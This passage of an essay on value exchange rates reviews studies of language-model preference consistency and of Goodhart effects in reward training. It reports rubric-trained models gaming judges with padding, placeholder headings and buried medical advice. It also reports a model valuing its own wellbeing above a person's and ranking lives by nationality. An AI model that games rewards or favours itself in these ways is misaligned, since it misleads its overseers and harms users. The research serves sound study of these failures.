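The second term is always less than 1, so no amount of comfort outweighs a life. (If the higher value can come in any amount, and not just in whole numbers, no such function exists, as Debreu showed.)

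If Mira maximizes the expected value of this score under risk, raising her comfort from 1 to 2 adds about 0.17, while a one-in-a-million chance of losing a life subtracts 0.000001. She will accept the risk, so lives no longer have absolute priority. To keep that priority, she has to refuse every increase in the chance of a death, however small, for the sake of comfort. She then violates continuity, the last of Gustafsson's four axioms. Continuity requires that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will choose a gamble between X and Z over Y when the chance of Z is small enough. Gustafsson's example of a violation is someone who prefers two chocolate bars to one, prefers one to sudden death, and won't accept any risk of death for the second bar.

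Almost everything Mira does slightly changes the chance of a death. If driving to a concert adds a one in ten million risk of death, she stays at home. If checking the cooker again lowers the risk of a fire by one in a billion, she does that instead of going to bed. Comfort affects her choice only when two options carry exactly the same risk, which hardly ever happens, so in practice she behaves as if she had only one value instead of two.

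She might try to ignore small differences in risk. Say she ignores any difference below one in a million, the concert adds 0.6 in a million, and a party afterwards adds another 0.6. Then she prefers the concert to staying at home, and the concert with the party to the concert alone. But the two together add 1.2 in a million, so she prefers staying at home to doing both. Her preferences now form a cycle, and anyone can exploit her by charging a little for each trade around it. She could avoid this cycle by treating every total below one in a million as zero, but then she would ignore the risk of each of ten thousand separate evenings at 0.6 in a million, which together carry a 0.6% chance of a death.

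If Mira keeps giving the prevention of deaths strict priority over money, no money pump works against her, because her preferences are complete and have no cycles. But Gustafsson offers what he calls "almost a money-pump argument". Mira will pay, say, $10 to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a death, and the same amount to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance. A trader can therefore collect her money while giving up almost nothing. Gustafsson admits that the principle behind this argument may be less plausible than the ban on paying for what one could have kept for free.

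It does seem weaker. The trader gives up almost nothing by ordinary standards, but by her own standards Mira gains more than $10 could ever be worth. She would also refuse if a $10 smoke alarm would lower the risk further, since she, like Robert, wants her money to prevent as many deaths as possible. The complaint against her is that she is a fanatic, which is an objection to what she values. If so, the money pumps do not refute absolute priority, though few people who say they hold it would want to live by it.

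Giving one value priority over the others causes fewer problems when the priority covers only the agent's own acts. An AI system that must never disable its shutdown button usually has thousands of actions available that leave the button alone, and it can use its other values to choose among them. But suppose it has to install an update that has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the button by accident. If the priority also covers that chance, the system will spend all its time testing updates. To prevent this, its designers need an exchange rate that sets how much work is worth giving up to make the chance slightly smaller.

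## How consistently language models trade values

Developers train a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, on large amounts of text and then on ratings of its answers. Whatever exchange rates it has come from that training, since developers rarely write them in directly. Researchers look for these rates the way we found Nadia's, by offering the model choices and inferring the rates from what it picks.

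Researchers' results on how consistently language models trade values seem to conflict, mostly because they tested different kinds of consistency. They tested whether rates are free of cycles, stay the same at every quantity, or stay the same in every context. Some researchers find hardly any cycles, while others find rates that double when the model writes for a different audience.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

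Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair ten times in each order, because the order can sway the answer.

They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Their formula gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and sets the chance that the model picks x over y at

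P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the bell-curve function that gives 50% when the averages are equal and approaches 100% as x pulls ahead. The spread allows the formula to treat an occasional odd answer as noise.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the preferences of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The utilities predicted 92.0% of the preferences between pairs that had been left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The fit could have failed, because each outcome has to keep the same utility in every comparison, whereas a utility function over whole histories can fit any behavior. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with a quarter for random preferences. The fit was better for models that scored higher on a general knowledge test, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge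 as models grow.

This is evidence that the models' preferences contain few cycles, but the test is fairly easy. The outcomes range from a coffee mug to an asteroid impact, and any model that can distinguish trivial outcomes from catastrophic ones will rank most triples without a cycle. The test also checks only the ranking, not whether the exchange rates multiply correctly.

To estimate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked models about quantities, such as N lives in a given country, and fitted a utility curve u = a ln N + b for each country. Two groups of lives are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If two countries have the same a, one life in the second is worth e^((b₂ − b₁)/a) lives in the first. By this method, GPT-4o treats about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life, and it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked outright,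 it may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

The calculation turns small differences in utility into large exchange rates. Suppose a model's utility for Japanese lives is 1.15 higher than for the same number of American lives. If a is 0.5, the exchange rate is 10 to 1. If utility depends half as strongly on the number of lives, so that a is 0.25, the same difference gives a rate of 100 to 1. A model whose answers slightly favour one country and depend little on how many people are involved will appear to value that country's people enormously more. This may partly explain GPT-4o's rate.

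The method allows exchange rates to vary with quantity, so it doesn't test whether they are constant. If the value of a differs between two countries, the exchange rate between lives in one and lives in the other changes with the number of lives at stake.

### A hundred ladders

Ranking similar outcomes is harder than ranking very different ones, such as a mug and an asteroid. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the same list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder with seven rungs. A ladder about religious freedom might start with a ban on private worship and end with legal protection for every faith. After human reviewers and GPT-5.5 checked the ladders, the researchers kept 100.

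They compared every rung with the same 30 outside outcomes, repeating each comparison 20 times. A model that prefers higher rungs should choose a higher rung over a given outside outcome at least as often as it chooses a lower one. If it picks rung 4 over an outside outcome 50% of the time, it should pick rung 5 over that outcome at least 50% of the time. Each model has 3,000 series of seven win rates, one for each pairing of the 100 ladders with the 30 outcomes. A series passes the strict test only if the win rate never falls from one rung to the next.

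| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Clear upward trend, off | Clear upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

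"Reasoning on" means the model writes out its thinking before it answers. This helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5. Size didn't reliably help, since GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both modes. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers overstated how coherent these models are.

The strict test is harder to pass than the no-cycle condition. A model whose win rate falls from 90% to 80% as the rung gets better fails the strict test, but it still prefers both rungs to the outside outcome, so it has no cycle. A cycle requires the win rate to fall from above 50% to below it. A series also fails the strict test if even one of its six steps goes the wrong way. If wrong steps were independent, a score of 58.6% would mean that about one step in twelve went the wrong way, and 74.3% about one in twenty. Most of the falls seem to be small, since a curve that never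 falls fits the average series closely.

Even so, the falls are hard to dismiss as noise. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time, which removes most of the randomness. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 put the rungs of a ladder in the right order 99.4% of the time when it compared them directly. So it ranks rung 5 above rung 4 when comparing the two, but sometimes treats rung 5 as worse when each is compared with something else.

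The test is also too lenient in one respect. A series of seven zeros never falls, so a model that ignores the rung completely will pass. Giving the same answer at every rung is sometimes right, because every rung of a ladder about religious freedom should beat an asteroid impact. But Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest strict score in the table and the smallest share of series with a clear upward trend, and its average win rates hardly rise from the bottom rung to the top. Reasoning also made clear trends rarer in all six models. Some of the improvement with reasoning may therefore come from models giving the same answer at every rung.

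With reasoning on, the models passed 89% of the time on life and species, but 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people who write about religion and freedom disagree with each other, and that the models reproduce these disagreements.

### Prices for flights and risk

Neither of these studies asked a model to trade around a loop, but Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) came much closer in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of what somebody wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel, and asked for that person's trade-offs in dollars. The models were estimating someone else's exchange rates, as they often do in software that shops or books on a person's behalf.

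Suppose a model estimates that swapping flight A for flight B is worth $40 to the traveller, and that swapping B for C is worth $30. Swapping A for C should then be worth $70. If the model's estimate is $90, a traveller who follows its advice could pay $90 for the direct swap and accept $70 to undo it in two steps, losing $20. Comparing the direct estimate with the sum tests for cycles among exchange rates, and the test included 96 such comparisons for each model.

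Claude Opus 4.8 gave answers that differed by more than chance would explain in 68.8% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 53.1%, GPT-5.5 in 38.5%, and the much smaller Qwen 3.6 27B in 6.2%. The first three are the most recent commercial models in any of these studies. Qwen is probably not the most consistent model, though. When Ford and colleagues gave each hotel room the dollar value that best fitted a model's answers, Qwen's answers missed by 44.9% of the price, the largest error of the six models. Its 6.2% is probably low because its answers vary more from one run to the next, which makes a real inconsistency harder to detect.

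For flights and apartments, the models missed by only 1.6% to 6.1% of the price. The errors in the loops also grew with the number of steps. When Ford and colleagues divided a change into eight or sixteen small swaps instead of two, the sum was further from the direct answer.

The models were less consistent when the form of the question changed. Ford and colleagues asked them for the most the traveller would pay for each of two items, then compared the difference with the value the models gave to swapping one item for the other. Depending on the model, the two values differed by more than chance in 41.7% to 87.5% of 48 comparisons, and in one to six of these they favoured opposite offers. The items were the same and only the question differed, so the models failed to apply the same rates in every context.

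Some of the disagreement might be reasonable, though. The subtraction works only if a dollar always counts the same, and that assumption also made a sensible student look exploitable when she bought bread. A traveller with only $300 might pay at most $300 for either of two flights, and still want $50 to swap the better one for the other. Ford and colleagues leave tight budgets out of their theory, so a model that took a tight budget into account would look inconsistent.

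In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied how twelve models trade return against risk. Each question offered two portfolios that differed in expected return and in standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. For seven of the models, they calculated choice probabilities from the internal scores used to pick the next word, instead of estimating them from repeated answers. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk, and preference cycles were rare in nearly all of them.

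Buchanan and Foster summarize each model's rate with the formula u = μ − β(μ² + σ²), where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. The models' values of β run from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Suppose the standard deviation of a portfolio with an expected return of 8% rises from 20% to 30%. To compensate, the expected return would have to rise to about 9.6% for the least cautious model and almost 16% for the most cautious. Models that disagree this much can each be consistent. The formula also requires a larger increase in return for each additional point of standard deviation, so a good fit is no evidence of a fixed rate between the two.

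The same experiment shows a problem with forced answers. When the two portfolios were identical, several models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, chose almost entirely by label or position. Asking in only one order would therefore suggest a strong preference where there was nothing to prefer. Asking in both orders and averaging gives 50%, which is right for identical portfolios. But a model with a gap in its preferences, like Leah's between accountancy and clowning, would also score 50% if it chose by position whenever it had no preference, and we would mistake the gap for indifference.

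We could use ladders to tell the two apart, since a model with a gap would keep choosing each option about 50% of the time even as one of them improved over several rungs. Ajayi and colleagues found that most win rates were close to 0 or 100%, so their data show little sign of gaps. However, none of the models could answer "neither", which may have hidden some gaps.

Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the original two. In every model this changed the relative odds of choosing the original two, though it rarely reversed their order. Sen's dinner guest had a reason to treat an apple differently when it was the last one, but adding a worse portfolio seems to give an investor no reason to reconsider the other two. This therefore looks like a real failure to keep the same preferences in different contexts.

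### The same question in a news article and on Reddit

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether context affected their results by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, changing the labels and putting the questions after long passages of code. GPT-4o's utilities barely changed, but none of these variations gave the model a different reason for answering.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between two outcomes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. In a fifth, neutral condition, they asked only the question. The models could reason briefly before answering. Including a second experiment on how models rank countries, the researchers collected over 1.2 million choices.

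The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between any two, where 1 would mean the same order. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in that region when the task was a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

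The exchange rates varied more. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the largest rate across the five contexts by the smallest. The median ratio averaged 2.47 across the models. It was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, the steadiest of the five models, and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These rates are not numbers of lives per life, as in Mazeika's study. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. A rate of 2 means that the first outcome is twice as far from "no change" as the second. This makes the result depend on where "no change" falls:

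| | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of A | 2 | 2 |
| Utility of B | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of "no change" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rate once "no change" is set to zero | 2/1 = 2 | 1.5/0.5 = 3 |

The model compares A with B in the same way in both contexts, but the rate rises by half. If B is close to "no change", the rate can become almost any size, which may explain why, for one pair in twenty in Mistral Small 4, the largest rate was more than 155 times the smallest. A better check is to measure everything against receiving $1 million, which should be well above "no change". Even then, the largest rate was on average 1.92 times the smallest.

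Noise also inflates the figure somewhat, because the largest of five imperfect estimates will exceed the smallest even if nothing has changed. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. But noise can't explain all of the variation between contexts. In the experiment on countries, changing the context significantly altered the choices of Llama 3.3 70B in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the answers.

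So the models don't keep the same rates across contexts, but this doesn't mean that their preferences are cyclic within any one context. Whether they ought to keep the same rates depends on what they were choosing. If they were choosing between outcomes such as deaths, Omar's defence that honesty at work and honesty at home are different goods doesn't apply, because a death is the same outcome in a school essay and on Reddit. The models may instead have been choosing what such an essay or post would say, in which case different rates wouldn't show that their own preferences had changed. Trhlik and colleagues don't try to separate a change in preferences from a change in the model's estimate of what the user expects.

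We also can't treat the bare question as the one that shows what the model really prefers, because this neutral context produced the second most unusual rankings of the five, after Reddit.

### Questionnaires and games

A model's answers to questions about hypothetical outcomes may not match what it does when it has something to lose. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared the two. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen sets of choices like those economists use to measure generosity and concern for the environment. They also had the models play three games with a scripted partner. In the first, each player gets ten tokens a round and can put some into a common fund. Each token in the fund returns less than one token to its contributor but more than one to the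 two players combined.

They fitted the same utility function to both kinds of choice. Leaving out a constant, it is

u = m[(1 − s)X + sY] − q|X − Y| + eE

where X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's, E is the effect on the environment, and the other letters are weights. The exchange rate between the two players' earnings depends on s. In the questionnaires, s was about a half for all three models, so a token for someone else was worth as much as one for themselves. In the games it was close to zero. If s were 0.05, for example, the model would give up a token only if its partner gained at least 19. The models also gave the environment much less weight in the games.

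A player who seems selfish may only be short-sighted, so Abels and colleagues allowed for random slips, limited planning and a habit of repeating the last move, and estimated these together with the weights. They also looked separately at the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for. All three models still took more for themselves than their questionnaire answers predicted.

The utility function assumes fixed rates within each game, so we could mistake rates that vary with quantity for rates that vary with context. If Karim had more free time in one game than in another, and we fitted a single rate to his choices in each, we would conclude that his preferences depended on the game, when they depended only on how much free time he had. Some of the difference between the questionnaires and the games could arise in the same way.

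A game might also be a good reason to weigh values differently. Someone who gives generously to charity can still try to win at cards without being inconsistent. But the differences remained when Abels and colleagues told the models what to value. When the models were instructed to care only about the environment, their environmental weight was 0.945 in the questionnaires and 0.985 in a game about averting a shared loss, but 0.423 in a game about a resource that can run out. That gap is harder to justify, since the instructions didn't make an exception for any game.

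### Consistency, prediction and trust

Ajayi and colleagues think these measurements matter because we can trust an agent only if its values are both reasonable and coherent. Without coherence, its choice in one situation wouldn't help us predict its choice in the next. Developers can test a model in only a tiny fraction of the situations it will face, so they have to rely on its values carrying over to the rest.

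The argument is convincing about prediction, but an agent can be predictable or coherent without being both. The diner with the pizza cycle makes the same swap every time, so she is easy to predict. An agent without cycles can be much harder to predict if its rates vary a lot from bundle to bundle.

The ladders provide some evidence of this. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple formula to 80% of a model's comparisons and used it to predict the rest from the rung and the outside outcome. Given one case where the model had chosen the ladder outcome and one where it hadn't, the formula correctly identified which was which 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% after they shuffled the rungs. Models that passed the strict test more often were generally easier to predict, but a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text was still fairly predictable, at 79.4%, even though only 10.1%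 of its series passed.

Those predictions used the same ladders and the same kind of prompt. For new kinds of task, the results of Trhlik and colleagues are a better guide. A developer who has tested a model with bare questions can expect its broad ranking of outcomes, but not its exchange rates, to hold when the model writes a news article.

People could trust a model whose exchange rates changed between contexts, as long as they knew how the rates changed. Omar's colleagues can rely on his honesty at the clinic without expecting him to be as frank at dinner. Some of the changes in the models' rates are regular. In the experiment on countries, all five models ranked poorer countries higher than usual when they wrote a video script. Someone who had measured this could allow for it, although she would have to measure each new context separately.

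Training can also set a rate directly. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its portfolio choices closely matched both levels. A rate learned from portfolios might still shift when the model gives the same advice in a Reddit post.

Consistency also isn't enough for trust, which is why Ajayi and colleagues require reasonable values too. A model that always counted ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life would be predictable, but no hospital should let it decide who gets a transplant.

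## What strong optimization does to fixed exchange rates

Developers often train a language model on a fixed weighted sum of several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The weights are exchange rates between the scores. Training then searches for answers with a high total. Optimization pressure is how hard and how widely it searches, and under enough pressure, fixed rates can lead to results that nobody would have chosen.

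### All the money on libraries

Suppose a city council has 100 units of money, and each unit buys one park or one library. It gives each park a weight of 1 and each library a weight of 1.01, and scores a plan by adding up the weights. Every unit it moves from parks to libraries raises the score by 0.01, however many libraries it already has, so it maximizes the score by building 100 libraries and no parks. If the weight of a library were 0.99, it would build 100 parks and no libraries.

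Now suppose the council allows for diminishing returns by taking the square root of each number before applying the weights. With x parks and y libraries, it stops moving money when 1/√x = 1.01/√y. That gives y = 1.01²x, or about 49.5 parks and 50.5 libraries. Cutting the weight of a library from 1.01 to 0.99 would now move just one unit from libraries to parks.

The jump to an extreme also depends on constant costs. Robert, the hospital administrator, counted every life equally and still paid for many programmes, because each one saved fewer lives per dollar as it grew. If every new library cost more than the last, even a council with fixed exchange rates might build some parks.

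### A wrong weight and a wrong shape

A tiny mistake in the weights can therefore reverse the whole plan, but this does little harm if the values really are linear. Suppose the council has swapped the weights, and parks should have the 1.01. Its 100 libraries are worth 100, and the best plan, 100 parks, is worth 101, so the council loses about 1% of the value it could have achieved.

The council does much worse if its weights are right but its score ignores the diminishing returns of its values. The 100 libraries are then worth 1.01 × √100 = 10.1, while the best split is worth 14.2, so the council loses 29% of the possible value. With ten equally important values, spending everything on one would lose 68%.

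Most of that loss comes at the end of the search:

| Parks | Libraries | Score with fixed rates | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100.5 | 14.21 |
| 40 | 60 | 100.6 | 14.15 |
| 20 | 80 | 100.8 | 13.51 |
| 10 | 90 | 100.9 | 12.74 |
| 0 | 100 | 101.0 | 10.10 |

A council that could move only ten units from an even split would lose less than half a per cent, so fixed rates work well for small changes. But if it could move everything, it would give up 2.6 points of true worth in the last step to raise its score by 0.1.

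Wrongly assuming diminishing returns does less harm. If the two values are really linear and the council uses square roots with the right weights, it loses at most about 11%, whatever those weights are.

The table is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes a worse guide once people start aiming at it. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), pursuing an imperfect measure typically helps the real goal up to a point and then harms it. A city that started with 90 parks and 10 libraries would gain from the council's plan until it had about 50 of each.

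The harm depends partly on the errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a plan's score as its true worth plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, plans with very high scores are still mostly good. If huge errors are more common than hugely valuable plans, the top-scoring plans mostly have huge errors, and among those plans a higher score indicates a worse result.

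### Values the objective leaves out

Suppose the city also needs clinics, but the score doesn't include them. The council with fixed rates builds none. The council with square roots also builds none, because diminishing returns spread its money only among the values in the score. If the city already has 30 clinics and the councils can sell them, both will.

The loss depends on how bad it is to have no clinics. If the three values matter equally and each contributes the square root of the money spent on it, a council that splits its money between parks and libraries loses 18% of the total value it could have achieved. If parks and libraries are no use to people without medical care, it loses all of it.

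The best-known theorem about such omissions comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. If the state of the world eventually settles as the robot optimizes, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest level. Otherwise the robot could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

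That outcome may be tolerable if the lowest level is tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the result must be worse than any standard we care to name. First, any change to the world must become impossible or undesirable if the robot takes it far enough. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Either diminishing returns in the person's values or rising costs can satisfy the first condition. If the values were linear and the costs constant, the robot might swap one attribute for another forever without changing the total, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

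Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Say the amounts start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and the site's software maximizes only the first two. Along the way, the amounts may reach 5 each, a total of 20. If no amount can fall below zero, they end at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1, which is worse than at the start.

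Their theorem covers any continuous objective that rises with the attributes it includes, even one with diminishing returns. They call an objective "fixed" if nobody updates it, even if its exchange rates vary from bundle to bundle.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) extends the result to agents that share some of their designer's aims. It builds on 1991 work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that employees neglect the parts of a job that are hard to measure. Suppose two qualities matter equally, but only one is measured, and the agent gives the unmeasured one half the weight it should. If each quality improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality instead of 50%. If each quality improves in proportion to effort, the agent puts all its effort into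 the measured one.

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designer wanted) is inevitable whenever evaluation is incomplete. But in this example the 80–20 split loses only 5%, so an inevitable loss can be small. They expect reward hacking to get worse as AI systems use more tools, because ten tools make 45 pairs that could interact badly, and checking every pair soon takes a lot of work.

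*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes. It assumes, roughly, that nearly all possible outcomes are worthless by the designer's standards. A robot that moves at random will then fall over and do no harm, while an extremely capable robot with a slightly wrong objective can bring about one of the worthless outcomes. To prevent this, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what is valuable. Limiting the robot's abilities by the right amount instead avoids the catastrophe and still produces something useful. This result doesn't depend on fixed exchange rates either.

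### When diminishing returns protect

In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that going to an extreme is sometimes the right response to uncertainty. He imagines a robot that earns a reward for each turn it spends on one of two squares, left or right, but isn't sure which. If the left square is slightly more likely to be the rewarded one, the robot should go there and stay.

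Armstrong points out that someone who cared only about the right square could have agreed to this policy beforehand, even though it seems unfair to that square. Before anyone knows which square is more likely, each has an even chance of getting all the robot's time, and going back and forth would waste turns on travel. Similarly, in the council's case, an even chance of 100 parks is as good as a certain 50 to someone who wants only parks and values each one equally.

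With diminishing returns, that person would refuse the gamble. If the value of parks is the square root of their number, an even chance of 100 parks or none is worth 5, while 50 parks for certain are worth about 7.1. Armstrong shows that even slightly diminishing returns make the robot keep returning to both squares. He thinks this explains much of our fear of extreme outcomes. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun seems much worse than one with both, so we know our values aren't linear even when we write them as if they were.

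According to Armstrong, diminishing returns protect us only if other conditions also hold. The agent must weigh all the objectives it considers possible, instead of following only the most likely one, and put them on comparable scales so that one doesn't win because its numbers are larger. It must also include the right objective among those it considers, and not penalize it for being complicated. Armstrong expects this last condition will be the hardest to meet. It is the same problem as the missing clinics, since an agent that never considers the right objective gives it no weight.

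A commenter on the post adds that the agent needs to know how quickly returns diminish, because a wrong guess causes a milder version of the same problem. The protection is also weaker when values oppose each other instead of just competing for money. If one value can rise only when another falls, the agent may have no good mixture to choose.

### Rubrics that pay by the item

Developers who can't check answers automatically often train models with a rubric, a list of criteria for answering a particular question. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually a weighted share of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that each criterion then adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard it is to meet. A correct decision about emergency care can add as much as a reminder to drink water.

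A model can meet each criterion only once, so it can't put all its effort into one. It can still, like Robert, get the easiest points first. That was right for Robert, who thought one life made up for another, but no number of reminders makes up for a missed emergency.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is how well its answers scored on rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is how well another AI model judged the answers to meet separate criteria that doctors had written.

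| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a shorter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, each group all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions that void them | 36.8 | 35.0 |

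Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and more than halved appropriateness. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters. The reply failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

We could have predicted this from the reward. Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

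*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) reports a similar reversal and attributes it to the rubric itself. In the paper's medical run with an accurate judge, strong AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but judges of the same kind without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points and lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

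About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than to list every way it could mislead someone. Mahmoud and colleagues admit that their evidence is correlational, but conciseness fell the most, as we would expect if hardly any criterion rewarded it.

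Models also exploit the judge's mistakes. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) trained models with a weaker judge and used a stronger one to check their answers to questions from a different source. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% and then fell by more than 21 points, while the training reward stayed high. Late in training, the model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about organization. Scores fell most on criteria that required real content, such as comparing findings or describing a study's limitations.

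### Changing the weights and setting minimums

Changing the weights, the obvious remedy, mostly failed in these experiments. It left appropriateness at 25.3 in the medical experiment above. Yang and colleagues tried a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differ most. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score late in training was 27.0% with this method and 28.2% with no intervention. They suspect the method put extra pressure on the criteria the model was learning to game.

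In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found something like the council's sudden jump. They rewarded a model for solving maths problems correctly and for keeping its answers under 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). The length limit was much easier to satisfy, and the model did so almost perfectly within about 100 training steps while its accuracy fell. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard maths competition by at most 1.3 percentage points, but the share rose clearly when they cut the weight to 0.25.

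Rewarding a short answer only if it was also correct worked better. With the training method that Liu and colleagues recommend, accuracy on the competition rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Brevity no longer had a fixed value, since a wrong answer got no reward for being short. Changing the weights also had a more gradual effect under this scheme.

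Some researchers change the weights during training. *SAW* (2026) reduces the influence of objectives that a model has nearly finished learning, and this improved results on two kinds of task. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) keeps rebalancing the objectives so that a model can reach undominated mixtures that no fixed weights select. Both methods can make a model better at the objectives it is given, but neither can add an objective that was left out.

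A minimum level for each value is another way to avoid extremes. If the council had to spend at least 20 units on each of parks and libraries, its fixed rates would put 20 units into parks and 80 into libraries, and it would lose about 5% instead of 29%. With a minimum of 40, it would lose less than 0.5%. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes training that sets minimum levels for some objectives and weights for the rest.

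Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tested a softer minimum. They changed the harmlessness reward so that a shortfall below a threshold counted double and improvements above it had diminishing returns. An AI judge preferred the resulting model to one trained on a plain sum in 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness, excluding ties.

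Removing the diminishing returns slightly lowered harmlessness and slightly raised helpfulness. Removing the extra penalty below the threshold sharply lowered helpfulness, because the model often avoided answering. The baseline was an equally weighted sum, so we can't tell whether a larger fixed weight on harmlessness would have worked as well.

### Fixed rates or a mistaken objective

When an agent uses fixed exchange rates, a small change in a weight can reverse its plans. Whether this makes the outcome much worse depends on what the agent should have been pursuing. If its values are linear, the loss from a reversed plan is about as large as the error in the weights. If its values have diminishing returns, fixed rates misstate the objective, and a capable agent loses a lot of value by optimizing for it. Omitting a value is a different mistake, and it can do just as much harm when the agent's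 rates vary.

The medical experiment gives a rough idea of how much each mistake matters. Training with the weighted sum lowered the model's appropriateness by 28 points, and better ways of combining the criteria recovered about 11 of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss largely to its best method still adding up several groups. But the paper also tests a version with every criterion in a single group, where an answer had to satisfy all of them to earn any reward. No criterion could then make up for another, and appropriateness was still only 36.9. This version gave the model less to learn from, which should have kept it closer to the untrained model's 54.1. So more than half of the loss seems to come from something other than fixed rates between the listed criteria, probably from omissions and the judge's mistakes.

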